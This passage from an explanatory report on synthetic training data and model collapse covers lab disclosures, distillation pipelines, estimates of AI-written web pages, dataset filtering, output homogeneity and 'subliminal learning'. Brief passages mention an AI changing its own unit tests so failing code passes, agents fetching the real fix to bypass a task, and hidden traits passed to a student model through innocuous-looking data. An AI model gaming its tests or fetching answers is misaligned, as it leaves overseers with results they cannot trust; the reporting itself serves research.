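In these examples, the model that generates the text is often not a predecessor of the model trained on it. NVIDIA trains its models on text from Alibaba's Qwen, and other companies then train on NVIDIA's data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose 12.5-trillion-token training set is about 70 per cent Nemotron data, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, some of it real and some generated. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another model that uses a Nemotron dataset, this one generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. That dataset's licence requires anyone who releases a model trained on the data to comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

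Nemotron and Motif 3 both learn from the same first copy, so sharing data in this way does not make the chain longer, but it does give many models the same flaws. If Qwen tends to leave a certain kind of detail out of its rewritten pages, every model trained on those pages inherits the omission. These shared errors would cancel out less than the independent errors assumed in the proofs about accumulating data. A closed loop would form if Alibaba trained a later Qwen on text from models that had learned from Qwen.

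Some developers train a model on text generated by an older model in the same family. Qwen3-Coder-480B generated training material for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is one step of the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. Unlike in their study, the older model worked from web pages or in programming environments where it could run its code.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks and briefly cover its training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) includes data the company generated internally among the sources. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists AI-generated synthetic data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", but does not specify how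 much of it a model wrote.

None of these lists gives an amount, names a generating model or describes a filter. OpenAI was slightly more specific when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, saying that new techniques let it train larger models with data derived from smaller ones. These disclosures show that all three companies use generated text, but not whether it makes up 1 or 60 per cent of pre-training.

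Reports on open models have gaps too, especially about agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2, among others. It concludes that synthetic data are central to how these developers train agents with reinforcement learning, but that the developers release neither the datasets nor detailed procedures. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the work or measure what the models may have lost by training on synthetic data.

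### When Meta's largest model learned from its own code

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a kind of failure that developers rarely disclose. During fine-tuning, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved at programming when they were trained on a larger model's output. But in early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter version on its own output was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". This result would be expected from the argument about outside information, since the largest version had no stronger model to learn from.

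Meta then added execution feedback. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a real piece of code, solved it and wrote unit tests. Software checked the solution for basic faults and ran the tests. If something failed, the model received the error message and revised its solution. Meta produced about a million dialogues like this, and about a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

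The report is weaker evidence than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that checking turned a harmful loop into a useful one. It gives no scores for the 405-billion-parameter model before and after Meta added the feedback, and the failure concerns code at the fine-tuning stage, not the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The check was also imperfect. Because the model wrote its own tests, the same misreading of a problem could appear in both the solution and the test, and after a failure the model could change the test instead of the code.

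### From a bug report to a training example

NVIDIA's method for teaching Nemotron 3 Ultra to repair software starts from problems that people reported. Suppose a user reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The table shows how the steps that NVIDIA describes would apply to this made-up example.

| Step | What happens | Information from outside the models |
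|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | NVIDIA takes the complaint from a public collection of real GitHub issues, along with the program's code | Yes: a person noticed the fault, and people wrote the code |
| 2. Attempt | A teacher model, either MiniMax-M2.5 or Qwen3-Coder-480B, searches the files and edits the date calculation | No: the edit comes from the teacher |
| 3. Feedback | The computer runs the code and returns the result, perhaps an error for leap years, and the teacher revises its edit | Yes: the result depends on what the code really does |
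| 4. Submission | The teacher submits its repair, and the software saves a record of every step | No |
| 5. Filter | Another program accepts or rejects the record | Yes, a little: NVIDIA's engineers chose the rules |
| 6. Training | Nemotron learns to predict the teacher's steps in the accepted records | No, though the teacher's skill is new to Nemotron |

The filter in step 5 rejects records that do not end in a valid submission. It also rejects records in which the agent keeps switching between edits and tests without progress, or spends most of its time reading files and hardly changes anything. Certain commands for exchanging code with other copies of the project are also forbidden, presumably because an agent could use them to fetch the real repair. A wrong repair could pass all these checks, so the program has to be run to check that it now works on 29 February.

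This process has little in common with Chinese whispers, because the teacher works from the original complaint and code and can test its repair. NVIDIA also built about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 typed commands into a live computer terminal and received the real response to each one.

Other pipelines replace the computer with a model. NVIDIA generates some conversations about tool use with both a simulated user and a simulated environment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes both approaches. In one pipeline, a program builds a working environment, such as a flight-booking system, and maps which tools need information from other tools. It then creates tasks by following paths through the map, so a task cannot call for a tool that does not exist. In another pipeline, based on descriptions of real occupations, a language model invents the tools'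 responses. If an agent asks for the price of a flight, the answer is a plausible guess. This may be good enough for teaching an agent when to ask for a price, but it adds no new facts about flights or about how real booking systems fail.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In the last stage of training, both DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra do learn from text that they wrote themselves. The method is called on-policy distillation. The developer first trains more than ten specialists, for example in mathematics or programming, partly with reinforcement learning. The final model, the student, then writes its own answers, and a specialist gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token. DeepSeek minimizes

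loss = sum over teachers of w × D(student ‖ teacher)

where w is the weight of each teacher and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The student's own text only determines which situations it practises. The corrections come from the teachers, whose extra skill came partly from rewards such as passing a test. The student therefore gets indirect access to outside information.

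The order of the two models in the formula affects how much variety the student keeps. Suppose a teacher gives one continuation of a proof a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. A student that always chooses the first has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.9), or only about 0.1, even though it has lost the second completely. If it always chose the second, the divergence would be 2.3. The loss thus penalizes the student heavily for choosing continuations with a low probability under the teacher, but only slightly for dropping a minority option. This may be an advantage for DeepSeek, which uses the method to combine skills, but it could also thin out the tails of the student's distribution.

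Tasks without a clear right answer have weaker checks. For these, DeepSeek has its model judge its own answers, guided by written criteria and a small number of human judgements, and trains it to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. The criteria and human judgements give the model some outside guidance, unlike the code models of Song and colleagues, which approved more and more of their own programs. But if the model makes the same error when answering and when judging, this training has no obvious way to detect it.

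The table summarizes the main disclosures.

| Report | Generated data | Real source | Generating model or method | Filter or check | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | Over 8 trillion tokens | Selected web pages and code | Rephrasing based on BeyondWeb | Selection of source material | Pre-training |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2.1 trillion tokens of newly rephrased text | Common Crawl pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Quality ratings | Pre-training |
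| *Kimi K2* | At most two rephrasings per large collection | Factual and mathematical texts | An unnamed language model | Comparison with the source, for factual texts | Pre-training |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Several question-and-answer pairs per page | Common Crawl pages | Qwen3-Coder-480B | The generator may decline a page | Mid-training |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | About 370,000 terminal conversations | Public collections of tasks, plus generated tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responses from a live terminal | Fine-tuning |
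| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model's own attempts; amount not given | Tasks with tests or written criteria | The model itself | Over ten teachers | After pre-training |

### AI systems that work on their successors

Developers also use models to help build new models, a loop that is easy to confuse with model collapse. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also concerns who does the work of building a model, whereas model collapse concerns the text the model learns from.

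For example, Claude might write a program that removes duplicate pages from a web crawl. The next model would learn from the remaining pages, and people might have written all of them. Conversely, a team working without AI could train a model entirely on its predecessor's unfiltered output. The risk of collapse would then be high even though Claude had done none of the research.

The two loops can overlap when AI systems decide what goes into the training data. *K2-Horizon* describes one pipeline in which agents build the practice tasks and other agents review them. A poor choice of tasks could then affect the next model even if every accepted answer was correct. But a percentage of research work is not enough to determine how often this happens or whether it does any harm.

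### What continued progress shows

Leading models have not got worse overall. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds no slowdown in the trend since late 2024.

In some experiments with repeated training, models became incoherent within three generations. If leading developers' methods had this effect, it would have shown up in these scores. Continued progress therefore rules out rapid overall collapse under current practice. It is much weaker evidence against slow damage, because less than two years separate o1 from Astra, enough time for only a few generations of models. The simplest theories predict little average loss over so few rounds, even when they predict eventual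 total collapse.

The rise also doesn't rule out harm from generated text. Suppose more computing power and better methods raised the index by 30 points over this period and generated text lowered it by 6. The index would still have risen by 24. Developers change all of these at once. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's website, credits the gains of its newer model K3 to changes in the network's design together with "refined training and data recipes".

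Only a controlled comparison could separate these effects, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a small one. The researchers took a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters and continued training it on 10 billion tokens of real web text, of questions and answers generated from the same documents, or of both. The average scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9 per cent respectively. They chose the real text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics. For a leading model, a comparison like this would require paying for a second enormous training run. More real text of the same quality may not exist either, in which case the realistic alternative to generated text is to repeat old pages or use worse ones.

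DeepSeek-V4-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Before fine-tuning, it still scored higher on a version of SimpleQA (30.1 per cent compared with 28.3) and on a test of local knowledge in many languages (42.2 compared with 38.7). It scored lower on one of the two programming tests and on a set of competition mathematics problems. These results show no general loss of factual knowledge, although DeepSeek attributes the model's gains to its design and training method as well as to the data.

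Generated text can also raise benchmark scores directly. NVIDIA wrote new questions modelled on the training examples of many public benchmarks, without using the test questions themselves. After a Nemotron model trained on them, its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 31 to 42 per cent, while its average in mathematics hardly changed. The gain may reflect partly real knowledge and partly practice with the style of the questions. An index built from benchmarks can't separate the two, and it would not show a loss in anything the benchmarks don't cover.

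The inference from progress is also weak because the companies at the top of the index disclose the least about their data. Astra's score shows that OpenAI's methods have not led to collapse, but it doesn't show how much generated text those methods involve. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Trinity Large are better evidence because their developers used generated text on a very large scale and still obtained capable models, though much of that text was derived from real pages.

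## Whether machine-written web pages have harmed newer models

Shumailov and colleagues originally warned about contamination by unlabelled web pages. Developers choose neither the source nor the generating model for these pages, though they choose both when they generate text on purpose. For such pages to harm a newer model, a crawler has to collect them, they have to pass the developer's filters, and the model has to perform worse than it would have without them. Researchers have observed generated pages in web crawls on a large scale and traced machine-made text into a released training set. No published experiment has yet shown that a model got worse because of this text.

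### How much of the web models have written

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, August 2026) examined 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls by Common Crawl, using Open Pangram, a language model that recognizes generated text. In the July 2026 crawl, Open Pangram flagged 10 per cent of all pages, but 35 per cent of those with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

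The figures differ because a crawl also collects old pages. The detector flags about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, so both figures would be right if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were newer than ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random sample of the web.

The result also depends on how much generated text a page must contain before it counts as machine-written. Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, examined 900,000 new English pages in April 2025, one from each website. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reports that 2.5 per cent were wholly generated, 71.7 per cent were mixed and 25.8 per cent were wholly human. The 74 per cent in the title therefore includes pages written mostly by humans.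 Law's breakdown of the mixed pages is ambiguous, but on either reading 28 to 39 per cent of all the pages were more than 40 per cent generated, which is close to Pew's figure for newer pages. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to launch for customers, and gave no error rate.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 pages with publication dates. Graphite found that generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two were about equal afterwards. Axios also mentions a forecast, which it attributes to a 2022 Europol report, that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026. All these counts are well below 90 per cent.

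Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 crawls and corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

| Count | Pages | What counts as generated | Share |
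|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | Generated or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Wholly generated | 2.5% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any generated text | 74% |
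| Graphite | Dated articles, from November 2024 | Articles classed as AI-generated | About half |

### How detector errors distort a count

A detector misses some generated pages and wrongly flags some that people wrote. If p is the true share of generated pages, it flags

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the proportion of generated pages that it catches. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any generated text to find, it flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that combined English with another language. Site templates seem to have caused many of these false alarms. On English test texts that a model had written, its sensitivity was about 72 per cent.

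Uncorrected counts of flagged pages can overstate a small share of generated pages and understate a large one. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 English pages, or 2 per cent, are generated. The detector catches 144 of them and wrongly flags 441 of the 9,800 human pages. Counting flags would give 5.9 per cent, almost three times the true share, and three out of four flagged pages would be human. If the true share were 25 per cent, the same detector would flag only 21 per cent, because the generated pages it missed would outnumber the false alarms.

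The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and nobody has a labelled collection of generated web pages from which to measure the detector's sensitivity. For non-English pages, Visokay and colleagues relied on texts written by models from around 2023, of which the detector caught 36 per cent. If it catches twice that share on the web, their estimate of 17 per cent for those pages would fall by about half. They also used a second detector on English pages, but it did little better than chance, so their result depends mainly on Open Pangram.

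Pew used Open Pangram too, but its figure of 10 per cent is far below the 33 per cent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages alone. Correcting Pew's figure for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 72 per cent raises it to only about 13 per cent. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which may explain part of the gap. Pew also used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found to keep too many menus and other clutter (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Pew's lower false-positive rate suggests a stricter cut-off as well, which would miss more generated pages. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, so the true share of English pages that are machine-written could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

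### What gets into a training set

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. Penedo and colleagues documented each step in building FineWeb, Hugging Face's public collection of 15 trillion tokens. It combines 96 crawls going back to 2013, most of them from before ChatGPT. Excluding pages by crawl date is the most reliable way to keep chatbot text out, since a page collected in 2021 can't contain any. This doesn't help a developer who needs recent human writing, because a new crawl mixes old and new pages and most of them have no date.

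Deduplication removes pages that closely resemble one another. Penedo and colleagues compared pages by their five-word sequences. If two pages have a similarity of s, meaning the share of their combined sequences that appears in both, the chance that their program matches them is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This is 77 per cent for s = 0.75, 5 per cent for s = 0.5 and less than 0.01 per cent for s = 0.2. The program therefore catches most near-copies of a page, but it would miss a thousand chatbot articles on the same topic if each were worded differently.

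FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately because removing duplicates across all the crawls produced worse models. A page that has stayed online since 2013 can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, while a page from 2024 can appear only a few times. This repetition of older pages probably dilutes the generated text in the collection.

Simple rules then discard pages where few lines end in punctuation, much of the text repeats or most lines are very short. These rules work well against crude machine-made text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of junk pages. Only 3 per cent of the archived maze pages passed a reproduction of FineWeb's filters. The study also searched two of the crawls in a later release of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents in total. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those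 crawls, and one was in FineWeb.

But rules about form do not detect errors of content. The same researchers tested code from Poison Fountain, a tool that supplies faulty code to crawlers. The filters of another dataset, StarCoder2, kept 93.6 per cent of it, although about two-thirds of the audited code had defects. Chatbot prose presumably passes FineWeb's rules just as easily, because it has complete sentences and regular punctuation.

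Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Su, Kong and colleagues note in *Nemotron-CC* (2025) that such filters can remove 90 per cent of the data, so even a modest difference between the scores of human and generated pages could greatly change the share of generated pages that remains. Suppose that 24 per cent of pages are generated and the classifier keeps 10 per cent of the human ones. The generated share rises to 39 per cent if the classifier keeps 20 per cent of the generated pages, and falls to 14 per cent if it keeps 5 per cent of them.

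The way developers train these classifiers gives some reason to expect a rise. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection of educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages and trained a classifier to imitate its ratings. *Gaperon* (2025) describes another widely used classifier, DCLM, whose examples of good text include generated instructions from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. Classifiers trained in these ways may well give high scores to the tidy explanations that chatbots write. However, the experiment in *Gaperon* tested how classifiers rank text resembling benchmark questions, not how they rank generated web pages.

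The choice of topics probably has the opposite effect. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally more text on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. Generated text is most common on commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Running a detector over the same crawl before and after filtering would show which effect is stronger, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for chatbot prose.

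Developers can also license text from publishers. Older books and newspapers are safe from contamination, but recent articles may not be. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. A detector found signs of AI use in about 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers.

### Training on one crawl at a time

The FineWeb team also ran the most direct test of harm so far, described in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a post that accompanied the dataset in 2024. The team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters for each of the 96 crawls, each on a random sample of 27 billion tokens from that crawl after basic filtering and deduplication. The team then compared the models' average benchmark scores.

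Models trained on some crawls were far worse than models trained on others, and the team could not find out why. Those trained on the latest crawls did well. To see whether generated text might be part of the reason, the team counted words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl in spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The team concluded that generated text "does not seem to drastically harm" the newest crawls, but added that this may not hold for much larger training runs.

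This early test could have detected only a large effect. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 7 per cent of .com pages contained generated text in early 2024, less than a quarter of today's figure. If 7 per cent of the training text had been worthless, each model would have had about 25 billion useful tokens rather than 27 billion. That loss would be hard to see among crawls that already differed for unknown reasons. Newer crawls may also have improved in other ways that hid some harm.

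The models' size also matters. ChatGPT was much more capable than a model with 1.8 billion parameters, so these small models may have gained from distillation in a way that a leading model would not.

Repeating the test today would require a better measure than counting typical chatbot phrases. In Pew's samples of pages published after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of typical chatbot words more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, then hardly changed for two years. Over those two years, the share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 per cent. Newer chatbots may use these words less, so counting them would miss much of the recent growth.

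No published follow-up study seems to have trained models on crawls from 2025 or 2026, or to have added measured amounts of unselected generated pages to older text. Some later work examines only the text. *Future of AI Models* (2025), for example, tracks whether English Wikipedia pages in Common Crawl have become more similar to one another over time. Greater similarity might be a warning sign, but it would not show that models trained on those pages perform worse.

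A more convincing experiment would train otherwise identical models on versions of a 2021 crawl in which 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the text had been replaced with generated pages on similar topics from a 2026 crawl. It would also need a control with human pages from 2026, to separate the effect of generated text from that of newer content. Detector errors would blur the comparison. With the English error rates above, if 25 per cent of pages were really generated, about one in six flagged pages would be human, and more than a quarter of the generated pages would be missed and could end up in the control. Researchers would also have to test the models on rare facts and phrasings, separately from average benchmark scores.

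## What average scores can hide: rare knowledge, variety and inherited traits

A model can lose many rare facts while its average score rises, so rare facts need a separate test. In a test of 1,000 questions, for example, only 50 might concern facts that few documents mention.

| Questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 950 common ones | 760 right (80%) | 798 right (84%) |
| 50 rare ones | 20 right (40%) | 10 right (20%) |
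| All 1,000 | 780 right (78%) | 808 right (80.8%) |

The new model has lost half of its rare knowledge, but anyone who read only the bottom row would think it had improved. Scoring the rare questions separately helps only if the test has enough of them. If the new model had answered 15 of the 50 correctly instead of 10, the drop could easily have been due to chance.

One can accept that leading models keep improving and still argue that repeated training on generated text damages them in ways that benchmarks don't measure. No benchmark can refute this claim in general, because every benchmark leaves something out, so the claim needs direct evidence of particular losses.

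### Strong skills and weak skills

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, looked for such losses in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks with example answers. They ran five rounds on each of five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new mathematics and science questions, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checked and corrected the answers. They then added 500 of these examples to all the earlier ones, including the human-written ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set.

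To see what happened to individual skills, the team had a language model list the skills each question requires. They then used DINA, a method from educational testing, to estimate which skills a model had mastered. DINA assumes that a student who has mastered every skill a question requires will answer it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and any other student 10 per cent.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training Llama 3 8B on synthetic questions improved some skills that were already strong, such as working with data and money. Some weak skills, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse. Charts for physics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science show a similar pattern, which Luo and colleagues call a "polarization of competence". This barely showed in the average score. With synthetic questions of the same kind, the model scored 78.3 per cent on GSM8K before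 training and 78.0 after five rounds.

Their proposed remedy, KITE, directs the new questions at the weak skills. Each round has four steps.

1. The team estimates the current model's skills and selects those with an estimated mastery below 30 per cent.
2. The model writes questions that require these skills, with a sampling method that favours unusual words more than normal sampling does.
3. The model answers each question ten times, and the team keeps questions on which the answers disagree moderately. If the answers all agree, the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong. If they disagree wildly, it is probably too hard.
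4. GPT-5 mini checks the answers before training.

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. For the "ordinary" synthetic questions, the model saw a few examples and wrote similar ones.

| Model | Before training | Human examples only | With ordinary synthetic questions | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.20% | 72.86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 59.98% | 61.52% |
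| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.79% | 48.44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.66% | 45.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.65% | 59.19% |

With ordinary synthetic questions, every model ended slightly above its starting point, so a developer who watched only this average would have seen progress. But every model would have done better without those questions. KITE beat human examples alone in all five models, but only by 0.7 to 1 point. The diagnosis of weak skills mattered most. Without it, Llama 3 8B reached only 43.2 per cent, no better than before training. In a longer test with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy kept rising for nine rounds, though the gains shrank.

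The evidence on individual skills is less reliable than the evidence on average scores, because DINA can turn a small change in correct answers into a large change in estimated mastery. Suppose 20 questions each require only algebra, and the method starts with even odds that the model has mastered it. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. A model with 11 correct answers would get an estimated mastery of 99 per cent, and one with 9 would get 1 per cent. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a heuristic for steering the questions, not as calibrated measurements.

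They also did not repeat the diagnosis after using KITE, so KITE may have raised the average score without improving the weak skills. Some of the gain may come from distillation from GPT-5 mini, although the competing methods used the same model as a checker.

### How alike the answers of different models are

Many questions have no correct answer, and models' answers to these may become less varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

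In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score well above 0.2 even if they have nothing else in common. The team therefore measured pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

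| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20 to 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 61% |

By this comparison, models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same request. (The 61 per cent comes from a run by Jiang and colleagues with a sampling method meant to increase variety.)

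The clearest sign that models give similar answers is their metaphor for time. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor for time, about 80 per cent of the answers used a river. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the share was 90 per cent. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so today. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

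If models are less varied than people, the cause may be something other than repeated training on generated text. Preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and a developer makes the preferred kind more likely, can narrow a model's output in a single generation, before any successor learns from it. Suppose a model uses a river in 40 per cent of its metaphors for time, and raters always prefer the river because it is familiar. If the model writes four metaphors per request and the developer trains it to imitate the raters' favourite, the share of rivers rises to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and conservative sampling settings also tend to reduce variety.

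Shared training data can also make different models alike. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination with generated text as possible explanations, but say that the cause remains unclear. Comparing models trained on web pages from before ChatGPT with models trained on recent pages, all before preference training, would help. If the models trained on recent pages were no less varied in their output, generated web pages would be an unlikely cause.

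### One model or many

If models differ enough, they might correct one another's errors instead of repeating them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, all copies of either OPT-125m or GPT-2. They split 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group and fine-tuned each model on its share. The models then continued passages of real text, as in the *Nature* experiment. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, then split it equally among the models for the next round of fine-tuning. They ran ten rounds and measured perplexity on held-out real articles.

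The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the real text, while each model in the group of 16 had seen only about 50,000 tokens. But the single model deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 improved. When perplexity was averaged over the rounds so far, the single OPT model led for only three rounds and the single GPT-2 model for two. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. With a 350-million-parameter OPT model, the single model deteriorated more, and the best group size rose to 16.

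Adding 10 per cent real text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between the groups, but larger groups still gained the advantage over time.

The design mixes two possible causes, because a model in a larger group also trains on less generated text per round. If that text is harmful, training on less of it helps even when the models are alike. Hodel and West acknowledge this and ran further tests that kept the amount of data per model the same. A pair of one OPT model and one GPT-2 model did better than two OPT models or two GPT-2 models. Two models trained on different parts of the real text also did better than two trained on the same part. Differences between models therefore seem to help even when each model trains on the same amount of data.

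Variety still declined over the ten rounds in every group, even with 16 models. The researchers measured it by how widely perplexity varied across passages when the models in a group scored them. Their main measure was an average, so the study cannot show whether the groups kept rare facts. Leading models may also differ less than these groups did, because they share so much training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

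A chain of models can also do harm by copying too faithfully. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats.
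2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

In the original account, the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so that both start from the same pre-trained parameters. These parameters affect both what a model writes about cats and which numbers it picks. An instruction about cats therefore slightly changes the teacher's numbers, and training the student to reproduce them moves it towards the teacher in other respects. In a model with different parameters, the same numbers would have no particular connection with cats. According to *Subliminal Learning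 Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that favoured cats named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. With the roles reversed, the figures were 1.7 per cent after training and 1.5 per cent before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting parameters, training text, size or architecture. Its experiments used models without chat training, and some gave the student the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which contain more information than sampled text. A shared base may therefore make transfer much easier without being necessary.

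It is also uncertain how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and in 50.4 per cent after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. The effect was weak when the set of added parameters was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

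A separate replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the central finding but found no effect in one model, Ministral. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

The usual checks offer little protection when subliminal learning does occur. A filter that can't detect the trait works no better than random selection. No individual number is wrong, so a unit test or an answer key would reject none of them.

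### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more visible case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent.

OpenAI traced much of this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company examined, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style during reinforcement learning tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

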